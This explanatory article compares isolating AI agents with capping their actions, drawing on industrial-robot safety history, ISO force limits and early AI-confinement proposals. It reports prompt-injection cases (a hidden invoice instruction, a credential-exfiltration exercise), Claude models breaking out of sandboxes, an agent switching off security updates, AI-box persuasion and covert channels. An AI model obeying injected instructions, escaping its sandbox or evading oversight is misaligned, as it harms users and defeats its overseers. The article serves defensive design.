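# Isolating AI systems versus capping the size of their actions

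## What is the difference between isolating an AI system and capping its actions?

Isolation and action caps are two ways to contain an AI system, meaning to limit the harm it can do if it goes wrong. Isolation limits what the system can reach, whatever it tries to do. For example, software with no network connection cannot send an email. An action cap limits how large, frequent, costly or permanent the system's actions can be. Something outside the AI model enforces the cap, as when a bank refuses every transfer above a set sum. Most working systems have some of each, but the distinction matters because isolation and caps leave different kinds of damage possible, and a company that has guarded against one kind can easily believe it has guarded against both.

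### Agents and tool calls

Containment matters most for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, rather than only giving answers. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) uses a wider textbook definition, in which an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. That definition would include a thermostat. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on a definition and instead lists common features: agents plan and make decisions with some independence, and they act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

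A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions provided by other software, such as looking up a record, sending a message or making a payment. The model makes a tool call by writing a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the model can decide for itself when to make a tool call. The protocol also requires the servers that offer tools to apply access controls and to cap the number of calls in a given time (rate limiting). Isolation and caps can therefore both be enforced at the tool call, where ordinary software can refuse a request before it has any effect.

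### Chance and damage

Risk has two parts, the chance of a failure and the damage it does. The definition in the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3* entry, combines the probability of harm with its severity, and IMDA likewise treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose an agent fails on one task in 1,000 and each failure costs $200,000. The expected loss is $200 a task. Cutting the chance to one in 10,000 reduces that to $20, and so does cutting the damage to $20,000. Cutting the damage is better, because if only the chance is cut, a $200,000 loss can still happen, and the lower expected loss relies on an estimate of a rare event that may be wrong.

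Training and supervision mainly reduce the chance of harm. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives figures for both. It tested training against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was around 5–6%, and an attacker who can keep sending documents can make that many attempts. More training of the same kind does not reliably help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may consist of the same one repeated.

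Supervision also misses some harmful actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of the permission requests it showed them. Most of those requests may have been fine, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw. An automated checker that now handles many of these approvals lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so no fix will eliminate prompt injection and designers have to reduce the impact of an attack as well as its likelihood. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of the technology.

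Isolation and caps mainly limit the blast radius, which is the most damage a system could do before something outside it stops it. To do this, they have to sit outside the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the blast radius depends on what an agent is able to do, and that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce it. On this view, telling an agent never to spend more than $500 is an attempt to lower the chance of overspending. The limit becomes an action cap when the payment software rejects a $501 transfer.

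The division isn't strict. Isolation also lowers the chance of failure, because an agent with no access to the open web encounters fewer hostile documents. IMDA accordingly lists access to external systems under both likelihood and impact. Some caps also lower the chance of failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures an agent's autonomy by the number of steps it takes between human checkpoints, and treats that number as a multiplier on the probability of a harmful action. Osogami proposes limiting the length of these unsupervised runs because people can vet single actions but can't vouch for a sequence of thousands.

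### Which things, and how much

Isolating an AI system limits what it can access, while capping its actions limits how much it can do to the things it can access. In practice, isolation is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the system has a password for the payroll database. A cap needs a number, and often a running count of what the system has already done.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to other agents, puts both halves into one formula for the largest possible blast radius:

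BR_max = R(S) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed}

R(S) is the set of resources within the agent's permitted scope. Each resource r has a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, which the infrastructure assigns when the company deploys the system. β_max is the agent's total damage budget, and β_consumed is the part it has used. The symbol ∩ means that the agent can access a resource only if it is within scope and its damage score fits within the remaining budget. Isolation reduces the set of resources within scope, while a cap reduces the set that fits within the budget. If an agent has a budget of 0.5 and has used 0.3, it can still access an in-scope resource scored 0.1, but not one scored 0.25.

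When the agent hands work to a second agent, the second agent's scope and remaining budget cannot exceed the first's, so delegation cannot increase the potential damage. But all of this depends on the scores. If a designer gives a dangerous resource a score near zero, the budget will barely protect it.

A read-only connection to a database is partly isolation, since the agent can reach this database and perhaps no other, and partly a cap, since the agent can make no changes there. Capping an action at zero is hard to distinguish from isolating the agent from that action. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that writes to live systems. But a read-only connection limits only what an agent can change, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, and anything the agent can read may also leave through its output.

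Designers commonly combine isolation with caps on actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes nested layers of containment that begin with a sandbox, a closed software environment in which a program runs without access to the rest of the machine or network. The next layers limit files and network traffic, followed by rate limits and budget caps. Tighter containment restricts what the agent can do, so designers look for the tightest containment that still lets it finish its task.

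### Three sources of failure

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker. Containment has to protect against all three.

The user may be malicious or careless. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a friendly email with instructions to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the instructions included reading the colleague's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences judge actions by what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the request came from the user. A block on outgoing data would have stopped the theft regardless of who made the request.

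A model can also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Cyber security guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. Better models don't straightforwardly solve this problem. According to Anthropic, they make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

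Outside attackers mostly have to reach the agent through something it reads or uses, typically by prompt injection. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for it. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays discovery.

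### An invoice agent in two designs

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads each supplier invoice, checks it against the company's orders and works out whom to pay, how much and into which account. The company could contain the agent either by isolating it or by capping its actions.

In the isolated design, the agent works on copies of the invoices and supplier records and has no connection to the bank, the live accounts or email. It writes a payment list, and a clerk enters the payments by hand. This prevents the agent from moving money, damaging the real records or sending anything outside the firm. The design also fits a rule in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*: if a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm can accept, the designer must either withhold the permission or use a separate process for the action that involves no agent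 and has its own authorisation.

The isolated design can still produce a bad list. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to replace a genuine supplier's account number with another. If the agent does so and the clerk copies the line, the money goes to the attacker. Isolation doesn't limit the amount, so a $60,000 line means a $60,000 loss unless the clerk or the bank catches it. The protection is only as good as the clerk's checking, and a clerk who has copied hundreds of correct lines is in much the same position as the Claude Code users who approved nearly everything. The company also pays for the clerk's time on every invoice, including routine ones.

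In the capped design, the agent pays suppliers itself, and the payment software limits it to $500 a payment and $5,000 a calendar day. The agent has the live supplier records and an email account, since it needs to ask suppliers about mistakes. The clerk handles only the payments that the caps block. The same malicious invoice can now cost at most $500 in one payment, and both caps apply whether the cause is a dishonest employee, a confused model or an attacker. If nobody notices, the agent could still make ten fraudulent payments of $500 today and ten more tomorrow. The design also gives the agent more freedom than some official advice recommends. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance would keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may call for human approval.

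A more awkward problem is that the money caps don't limit harm that involves no payment. A hijacked agent could email every supplier's confidential bank details to a stranger, and neither cap would apply, even if they were lowered to $5 and $50. Limiting the number of emails would help little, because one message can hold the whole file. Under the scheme in *Bounded Agents*, a designer could give the supplier file a high damage score, but a budget in dollars can't account for that damage. The isolated design prevents this leak because its agent has no email and its list goes only to the clerk.

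A company can also combine the two approaches, capping an agent's payments while isolating it from sensitive data. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm whose payroll agent appears among IMDA's case studies, sets a cap on the agent's combined bank transfer before each monthly run. It keeps salaries and account numbers inside a hardware-protected area and gives the agent only meaningless reference codes for employees.

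Factory robots are the usual precedent for choosing between the two approaches. Manufacturers first fenced robots off from workers, and later let some robots work beside people in some jobs because limits on speed and force made contact tolerable.

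## How did factory robots come out from behind fences?

Most early industrial robots could not detect a person beside them, so a heavy arm would repeat its programmed path even if somebody was standing in the way. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*, point out that a robot's moving parts carry a lot of kinetic energy and have no protective casing. Manufacturers therefore enclosed the whole area that the arm could reach. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, usually only authorised workers with special keys could go in, somebody had to turn the power off first, and only those workers could restart the robot.

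Fencing off a robot arm is the simplest form of isolation. If nobody is within reach, the arm can be as fast and strong as the job requires, and there is no need to work out how hard a blow a person could withstand. But people have to go inside to clear jams or make repairs, and the fence doesn't protect them there.

### A death inside the barrier

The man who died in the first documented robot-related death in the United States had got past the safety barrier. The US Centers for Disease Control's official report, *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), describes a die-casting plant in Michigan where a robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them into a press. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. A safety rail ran along two sides of the robot's work area, with a gate wired to an interlock (a switch that stops the machine when the gate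 opens).

On 21 July 1984 a 34-year-old operator entered the robot's work area while it was running, probably by going over, under or around the rail. An air gun lay beside him, so he may have been clearing scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a fixed steel pole four inches thick. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. His heart and breathing stopped, and he died five days later.

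The company had installed the pole to stop the arm if it ever swung out of control, and nobody had noticed that a person could get trapped between the pole and the back of the robot. Sanderson and colleagues, who investigated for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), advised against such posts. They also found that the operator might not have needed to climb, because there were unguarded openings of 32 and 19 inches at the ends of the rail. He had 15 years' experience of die casting and had finished a week's robot training about a month earlier. His colleagues had warned him about going in.

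The medical examiner found no sign of crushing. The force was apparently too small to break bones, but it lasted too long. The robot kept pushing because its program had not finished the movement. The worker at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers could not move the robot with its hand-held controller, and the plant's director of manufacturing had to use a controller from another robot to free the man. The investigators suggested software that would reverse the arm when it met an obstruction, and reported that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. The company responded by replacing the rail with a chain-link fence.

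Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four earlier deaths in Japan. A repairman climbed a fence, a second man climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and a third switched a robot back on before he was clear of it. In the fourth case, a worker started a welding robot without knowing that a colleague was inside. A better fence might have stopped the first two men but would have done little to protect the man in the fourth case.

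### Later deaths and injuries

The weak point of fencing is still that people enter the robot's space. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths in the government's census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the cases. In 78% of the cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, and many of those strikes happened during maintenance, when workers have a good reason to be inside the fence.

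*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used severe injury reports from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in leg and foot fractures. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same study and puts 32 of the 66 stationary-robot injuries at the fingers and hands. It lists causes including guards and interlocks that workers could easily bypass, power that nobody had locked off before maintenance, and detection systems that missed individual limbs. Sensors that replace a fence therefore have to detect a hand as well as a whole person.

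Opening a fence is also expensive. According to a paper that PPMA, a British machinery trade association, published online, shutting off the power and securing the robot's work area can cost thousands of dollars per minute in lost production. That cost is a strong temptation to leave the robot running while someone goes inside, and a commercial reason to look for another kind of protection.

### Four ways to share a space

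The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, defined four ways a person and a powered robot could share a space. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, explains how each works.

In a monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and stays still until the person leaves. The motors stay powered, and the control system checks that the arm has not moved. A worker can fit a part to the robot and walk away, and the robot resumes work without the restart procedure that a fenced area needs.

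Hand guiding lets the person and the robot move together, but the robot does nothing by itself. The operator steers it within set limits on speed and position, using a device that has an emergency stop. The robot stops when the operator lets go.

Speed and separation monitoring lets a robot and a person move independently as long as they stay far enough apart. Scanners, cameras or radar measure the distance between them, and the robot stops if they get too close. The safe distance depends on how far each can travel before the robot stops. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated it for an arm made by the German manufacturer KUKA, moving at up to 1 metre per second (m/s). The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.43 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed the standard assumes, covers 0.85 m. The arm travels about 0.10 m before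 it starts braking and 0.22 m while it brakes. The total is 1.17 m, and most of that is the distance the person walks.

Power and force limiting is the only mode in which a robot moving by itself may touch a person. The arm has soft or rounded surfaces, and it moves slowly enough that a collision stays within set limits on force and pressure. When it detects contact, it stops, and it may then back away to free the person.

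A monitored stop and separation monitoring are still forms of isolation because they keep people away from a moving arm, using sensors instead of fences. Force limiting is closer to an action cap. The robot will still sometimes hit someone, but force limiting reduces the harm, much as the $500 limit on the invoice agent reduces the loss when a payment is wrong.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

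The 2011 standard allowed contact, but designers still needed to know how much force was too much. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gave limits for each region of the body. By then manufacturers were selling "collaborative robots", or cobots, for work beside people, and the name encouraged the mistaken belief that they were safe by design. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that people who believe this may not take enough precautions around a cobot.

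The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), took in most of the 2016 specification but dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that an application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the task program and the objects the robot handles. The same arm may therefore be acceptable when it passes somebody a foam block but not when it holds a knife. The revision also reclassified the monitored stop as an ordinary safety function, which leaves three collaborative modes. Zanella and colleagues report that the force and pressure limits went into the new standard unchanged.

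Nelson Shea chaired the international committee behind the 2016 specification and works for Universal Robots, a cobot maker, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. She stresses that a protected work area doesn't need a fence. A company can instead use scanners, light curtains (beams that stop the robot when broken) or the robot's own safety functions. She expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

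The safety of a force-limited arm also depends on how it is used, as an accident at a chess tournament in Moscow shows. A Universal Robots arm broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent, although it had force limiting and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues attribute the injury to an inadequate risk assessment, a rigid gripper and the lack of a sensor to detect people. The ISO standard also covers only adult workers in industrial workplaces, not members of the public such as this child.

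### Where the limits come from

The force limits come largely from experiments on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the point at which each person began to feel pain. The specification also drew on earlier German recommendations on acceptable forces.

In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for using pain rather than injury as the limit. First, nobody has accurate data on the forces that cause mild injuries, partly because it would be unethical to injure volunteers to get them. Second, pain starts before injury does, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. Their experiment fits this assumption. They pressed a probe against 90 men until it hurt, took 4,050 photographs of the skin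 afterwards, and found only mild marks such as dents and redness. None of the men reported marks that lasted until the next day.

Slow pressure is a good model of a person trapped against a wall, but a less good model of a collision with somebody who can move. Such a collision starts with a short blow, and tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The specification therefore at least doubles the slow-pressure limits on force and pressure for contacts of less than half a second. Zanella and colleagues apply no increase for the skull, forehead and face.

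### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can limit the robot's speed before a collision but can't directly limit the collision's force, so the designer has to convert the permitted force into a permitted speed. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from a simple model in which a moving block hits a block at rest, with a spring between them. The moving block is the robot, which arrives at speed v and has effective mass m_R, the mass that counts at the point of contact. The block at rest is the body part, with effective mass m_H, and the spring is the person's flesh, with stiffness k.

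The spring compresses until both blocks move at the same speed, v*. Momentum is the same before and after, so

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*, which gives v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The two blocks together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy has gone into the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k, so at the highest permitted force, F_max,

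½ μ v_max² = F_max² / 2k

and therefore

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

By the time the person bounces away from the robot or moves along with it, the force has already peaked, so neither outcome affects the limit. Zanella and colleagues stress this because the specification's derivation assumes a collision with no bounce, which is unrealistic but doesn't change the limit.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values. The hand and the chest have the same limit for sustained force, 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kg. The limit doubles to 280 N for a brief impact. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The chest is softer, at 25,000 N/m, but has an effective mass of 40 kg. The specification's estimate of a robot's effective mass is half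 the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. The KUKA arm in the experiment by Svarny and colleagues had 23.9 kg of moving parts and no load, so its estimated effective mass is about 12 kg.

For the hand, μ = (12 × 0.6) / 12.6 = 0.571 kg, and

v_max = 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s

For the chest, μ = (12 × 40) / 52 = 9.23 kg, and

v_max = 280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s

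The robot may hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest, although the force limit is the same, because the hand is light and the blow pushes it away before much energy has gone into the flesh.

That stops being true if the hand is resting on a table. A trapped hand can't move away, which has the same effect in the model as a very large m_H, so μ becomes the mass of the robot. The contact may also last longer, so the lower limit, 140 N, applies. The table gives the resulting speeds for the 12 kg robot and for one with an effective mass of 100 kg.

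| Body part | 12 kg robot | 100 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 1.35 m/s | 1.32 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 0.15 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 0.58 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 0.26 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

Cobots are light partly because a heavier robot has a lower speed limit for contact with some parts of the body. The extra weight cuts the permitted speed by more than 40% for the chest, and for a trapped hand the limit falls to 5 centimetres per second, which is too slow for most work. It makes almost no difference for a free hand, because the hand is so light that μ stays small.

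### Small contact areas and sharp tools

The specification also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area, so the force can't exceed p_max × A, where p_max is the highest permitted pressure and A is the contact area. Svarny and colleagues used a chest limit of 240 N/cm² for a brief impact and assumed a contact area of 1 cm². That allows 240 N, a little less than the 280 N in the calculation above, and lowers the permitted speed from 0.58 to 0.50 m/s. If the robot carries a tool with a corner that has an area of 0.25 cm², the permitted force falls to 60 N and the speed to about 0.13 m/s.

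Conversely, Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. This holds only while pressure is the tighter limit. In the chest example, the pressure limit would allow 480 N over 2 cm², but the separate force limit would still be 280 N.

A blade or needle touches such a small area that there may be no speed that is both safe and useful. The German Aerospace Center tested this with a KUKA arm that carried tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle, mostly against lamb tissue and artificial skin. Hamrikova and colleagues report that without collision detection the tools went deep into the soft tissue. With detection and automatic stopping, the forces were much lower and the researchers saw no injuries. They still concluded that robots working with people should carry tools without sharp edges. That seems right, since the good result depended on the detection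 working every time, and a blunt tool still gives some protection when detection fails.

### Disputed thresholds

People differ widely in how much pressure causes them pain. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the pressure at which the neck muscle began to hurt ranged from 24 to 447 N per square centimetre. Men under 30 had lower average thresholds than older men at every body site tested, by up to about a third. All 90 participants were men aged 20 to 50, so the experiment provides little evidence about women or workers over 50.

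Their figures also cast doubt on the chest limit. Half of the men felt pain in the breast muscle at 67.5 N per square centimetre or less, and 90% did at about 110. Svarny and colleagues used a limit of 240 for a brief impact, which corresponds to about 120 for sustained pressure if it follows the rule of doubling. On those numbers, a robot pressing at that limit would hurt most of the men. The comparison is rough, because the two laboratories may have used different probes on different parts of the chest, and pain starts at a lower pressure than injury. But it suggests that "below the pain threshold" applies to an average volunteer under particular test conditions, not to everyone on a factory floor. According to the specification, its values are based on limited data and may change.

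Svarny and colleagues read the specification as forbidding any contact between a moving robot and a person's head, and programmed their robot to stop when near the head. Zanella and colleagues instead calculated a permitted speed for the face, about 0.2 m/s in the best case.

A more serious disagreement is about trapped body parts. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification lowers the force limit for sustained contact but keeps the rest of the formula, which assumes the body part can move away. For the hand and the 12 kg robot, this gives 140 / 207, or 0.68 m/s. The trapped-hand calculation gives 0.15 m/s, so if the hand is trapped, the specification's method allows the robot to move more than four times too fast. This matters because nearly half of the stationary-robot injuries in the OSHA reports were to hands and fingers.

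The rule for the robot's mass is also crude. It uses half the mass of the moving parts, but the effective mass depends on how the arm is bent and on the direction of the blow, and a designer can calculate it from those. The rule usually overestimates the effective mass, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. In some postures it underestimates the mass, and the permitted speed is then too high.

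### What force limiting costs

The main drawback is lower speed, and the less a robot's sensors can detect about the person nearby, the slower it has to move. Zanella and colleagues measured this for a Franka Emika Panda, a lighter arm than the KUKA. When the robot's effective mass was known in every posture and there was no risk of trapping anyone, it could approach a person's chest at an average of 1.55 m/s. Using the specification's simple rule for the robot's mass reduced the speed to 57% of that. Also allowing for the chance that the person was trapped reduced it to 27%, and to 14% for hands and fingers.

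Many factories have no system that can tell which part of the body the robot might hit, so they have to assume the worst case, a trapped face. That lowers the speed limit to 0.10 m/s everywhere, which for most parts of the body is between 5% and 7% of the reference speed. A robot this slow may be very safe, but a company would struggle to use it productively.

Combining two of the modes can recover some of the loss. Svarny and colleagues tried this with a KUKA arm on a mock pick-and-place task, in which a person regularly reached into the work area to swap an object. A depth camera tracked the person's head, arms and body. The simplest set-up measured distance from the robot's base, as a floor scanner would, so it had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m and stopped the robot whenever the person came within about 2 m. The best set-up let the robot run at 1 m/s while nobody was close, slowed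 it to 0.42 m/s when any tracked part of the body came within about 1.3 m, and stopped it only when the person's head came within about 0.6 m. (Each distance also had an allowance for the size of the body part.) The robot didn't need to stop for a hand, because at 0.42 m/s a collision with the person's arm or chest would have stayed within the force limits.

This arrangement finished the task faster than any of the other collaborative set-ups, including one that used the same slow speed but stopped for every part of the body. The result comes from one staged task with 20 repetitions, and neither the camera nor the software was safety-certified. Still, it shows that much of the time lost to isolation was spent stopping for contacts that a slower robot could have made harmlessly.

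Force limiting also restricts the jobs a robot can do, and few manufacturers would use a force-limited robot to lift a car body. EU-OSHA notes that collaborative robots have less reach and strength than traditional ones and carry lighter loads.

This may help explain why cobots are still a minority. IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* puts them at 10.5% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, and IFR's *Collaborative Robots* gives the number as 57,040. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, a compilation of public figures, puts their share at close to 12% for 2024. The whole market is growing too, and IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports more than 600,000 new robots in 2025.

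These shares measure sales, so they don't show how factories use the machines. A company can put a cobot behind a fence, or let people approach a conventional robot under separation monitoring. According to EU-OSHA, most cobots now in use either work near people on separate tasks or take turns with them. Manufacturers have taken down some fences but haven't replaced fencing as a general method.

### Can accident data show which is safer?

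The American data can't be used to tell whether force-limited robots injure people less often than fenced ones. A fair comparison would need the number of injuries for each hour that people spend near each kind of robot, in similar jobs. The two US studies count deaths and injuries, and they sort robots into stationary and mobile rather than fenced and force-limited. Sanderson and colleagues cite an older Swedish rate of one accident a year for every 40 robots in 1977, but it doesn't account for the hours people spent near the robots, and it comes from long before force limiting.

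The count of 41 deaths also ends in 2017, only a year after ISO published its force limits, so few of those robots are likely to have used them. The OSHA reports run to 2022 but include only severe injuries. If force limiting turned what would have been an amputation into a bruise, the collision would not appear in the reports.

Even a lower injury rate for force-limited robots would be hard to interpret, because companies choose them for light work and keep fences around the heavy and dangerous machines. The small number of severe injuries from an arm that screws lids onto jars is weak evidence of how safe a welding robot would be without its fence. For now, the argument for force limiting rests on the physics of collisions and on tests in which volunteers said when they felt pain. That is decent evidence about a single blow from a blunt tool, if the designer has correctly guessed which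 part of the body it will hit and whether the person can move away.

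## How are AI systems isolated in practice?

An isolated program is useless if nobody can read its results, so its designers have to decide what information may leave. The early proposals for isolating AI differ mainly in how much they let out.

### Early proposals

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program has to give the customer an answer without passing any of the data to the program's owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as a file saved where the owner can find it. A less obvious leak is the bill. If the owner gets a copy, the program can hide a message in the amount charged. A bill with 1,024 possible totals can carry 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The program can also send a message by varying how hard it works the computer, and another program can read the message from the slowdowns.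 Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

In one of the founding papers on isolation, Lampson judged that the simplest rule, forbidding the confined program to call any other program, was impractical because even opening a file involves the operating system. He proposed that the customer trust the operating system, confine every untrusted program that the first one calls, and control what goes into the bill and the covert channels. Enforcing this could take substantial resources, so he offered a less demanding option for customers who could tolerate a small leak. They could limit how much information a covert channel can carry, which is close to an action cap.

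Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried about the program itself rather than a dishonest owner, as Lampson had. He considered an AI on sealed hardware that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper, and asked whether it could persuade the gatekeeper to release it. In 2002 he played the AI in two online chats of at least two hours, and offered the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they kept him in. Tricking a gatekeeper didn't count, since the gatekeeper had to release him willingly. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out and that other people later repeated the result. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and calls the results anecdotal.

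An "oracle" is an AI with a narrower outlet, able to affect the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The isolated invoice agent is nearly an oracle, because its payment list is an answer that does harm only if the clerk acts on it.

Babcock and colleagues wanted a container for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The container would let out test results and logs but block every channel the developers had not intended, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk. It would also have to stop the AI from falsifying the logs, disabling its shutdown mechanisms or altering the hardware so that something survived a reset. They thought an untrusted AI above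 some level of intelligence shouldn't hold two-way conversations, and that above a higher level even its logs would need careful handling.

Their follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), sorts containment by how much it burdens developers. Heavy containment might restrict the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, which the container shuffles before anyone sees them. Babcock and colleagues expected competing developers to reject anything so restrictive. Light containment includes firewalls, software sandboxes and virtual machines, which they doubted would hold a superintelligent system. The commercial products described below rely mostly on light containment.

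### Layers of isolation

Engineers usually combine several layers of isolation, listed below roughly from weakest to strongest. The layers don't all protect the same thing. Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines make it hard for a program to take over the computer it runs on. The other layers limit what the program can contact or log in to, which matters even if it never breaks out.

A process sandbox is the lightest form of isolation. To open files or use the network, a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making requests known as system calls. A process sandbox blocks some of these requests, such as any attempt to write outside one folder. Anthropic rates the slowdown as very low. But the program still uses the computer's own kernel, so a bug in a permitted system call could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The Linux kernel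 documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox" by itself and only reduces how much of the kernel is exposed. Some programs also need such broad system calls that a secure filter may be impossible.

An ordinary container gives a program its own view of the computer's files and running processes, but it shares the host computer's kernel. gVisor, an open-source system, adds a second kernel between the program and the host. If the program requests its own process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own list and the host never receives the request. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. The attacker can still misuse anything inside the container, such as a customer database, and gVisor gives little protection against attacks that exploit the processor.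 Some software can't run on gVisor because it needs kernel features that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt.

Virtual machines go further and run a complete second operating system, which the processor's hardware helps separate from the host. gVisor's developers call them the gold standard for isolation, but they have to reserve memory in advance and start a whole operating system. They are also not automatically safer. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that the host code that imitates a virtual machine's hardware can be more complex than a system call, and complex code tends to have more bugs. gVisor's developers have an alternative to promote, but Anthropic also rates the strength of both gVisor and virtual machines as "excellent" if they are set up correctly. Virtual machines are a poor fit for tools that have to work with other programs on the host, such as a local database.

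A program inside a perfectly secure virtual machine can still send a confidential file to a stranger if it has an internet connection. Egress control prevents this by limiting which outside addresses the program can send data to. Usually all traffic has to pass through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list. OpenAI (2026) describes the list it uses for its staff's copies of Codex, its programming agent. Codex can reach OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login service without approval, can't reach the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar addresses.

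A list of approved sites still lets the agent do anything those sites allow. If a site accepts file uploads, the agent can upload files there, and Anthropic now suggests treating approval of an address as permission to do everything the site allows. Egress control also prevents open-ended research on the web. OpenAI restores some of this ability by giving Codex search results from a stored index instead of live pages, which reduces its exposure to hidden instructions but doesn't make the results trustworthy.

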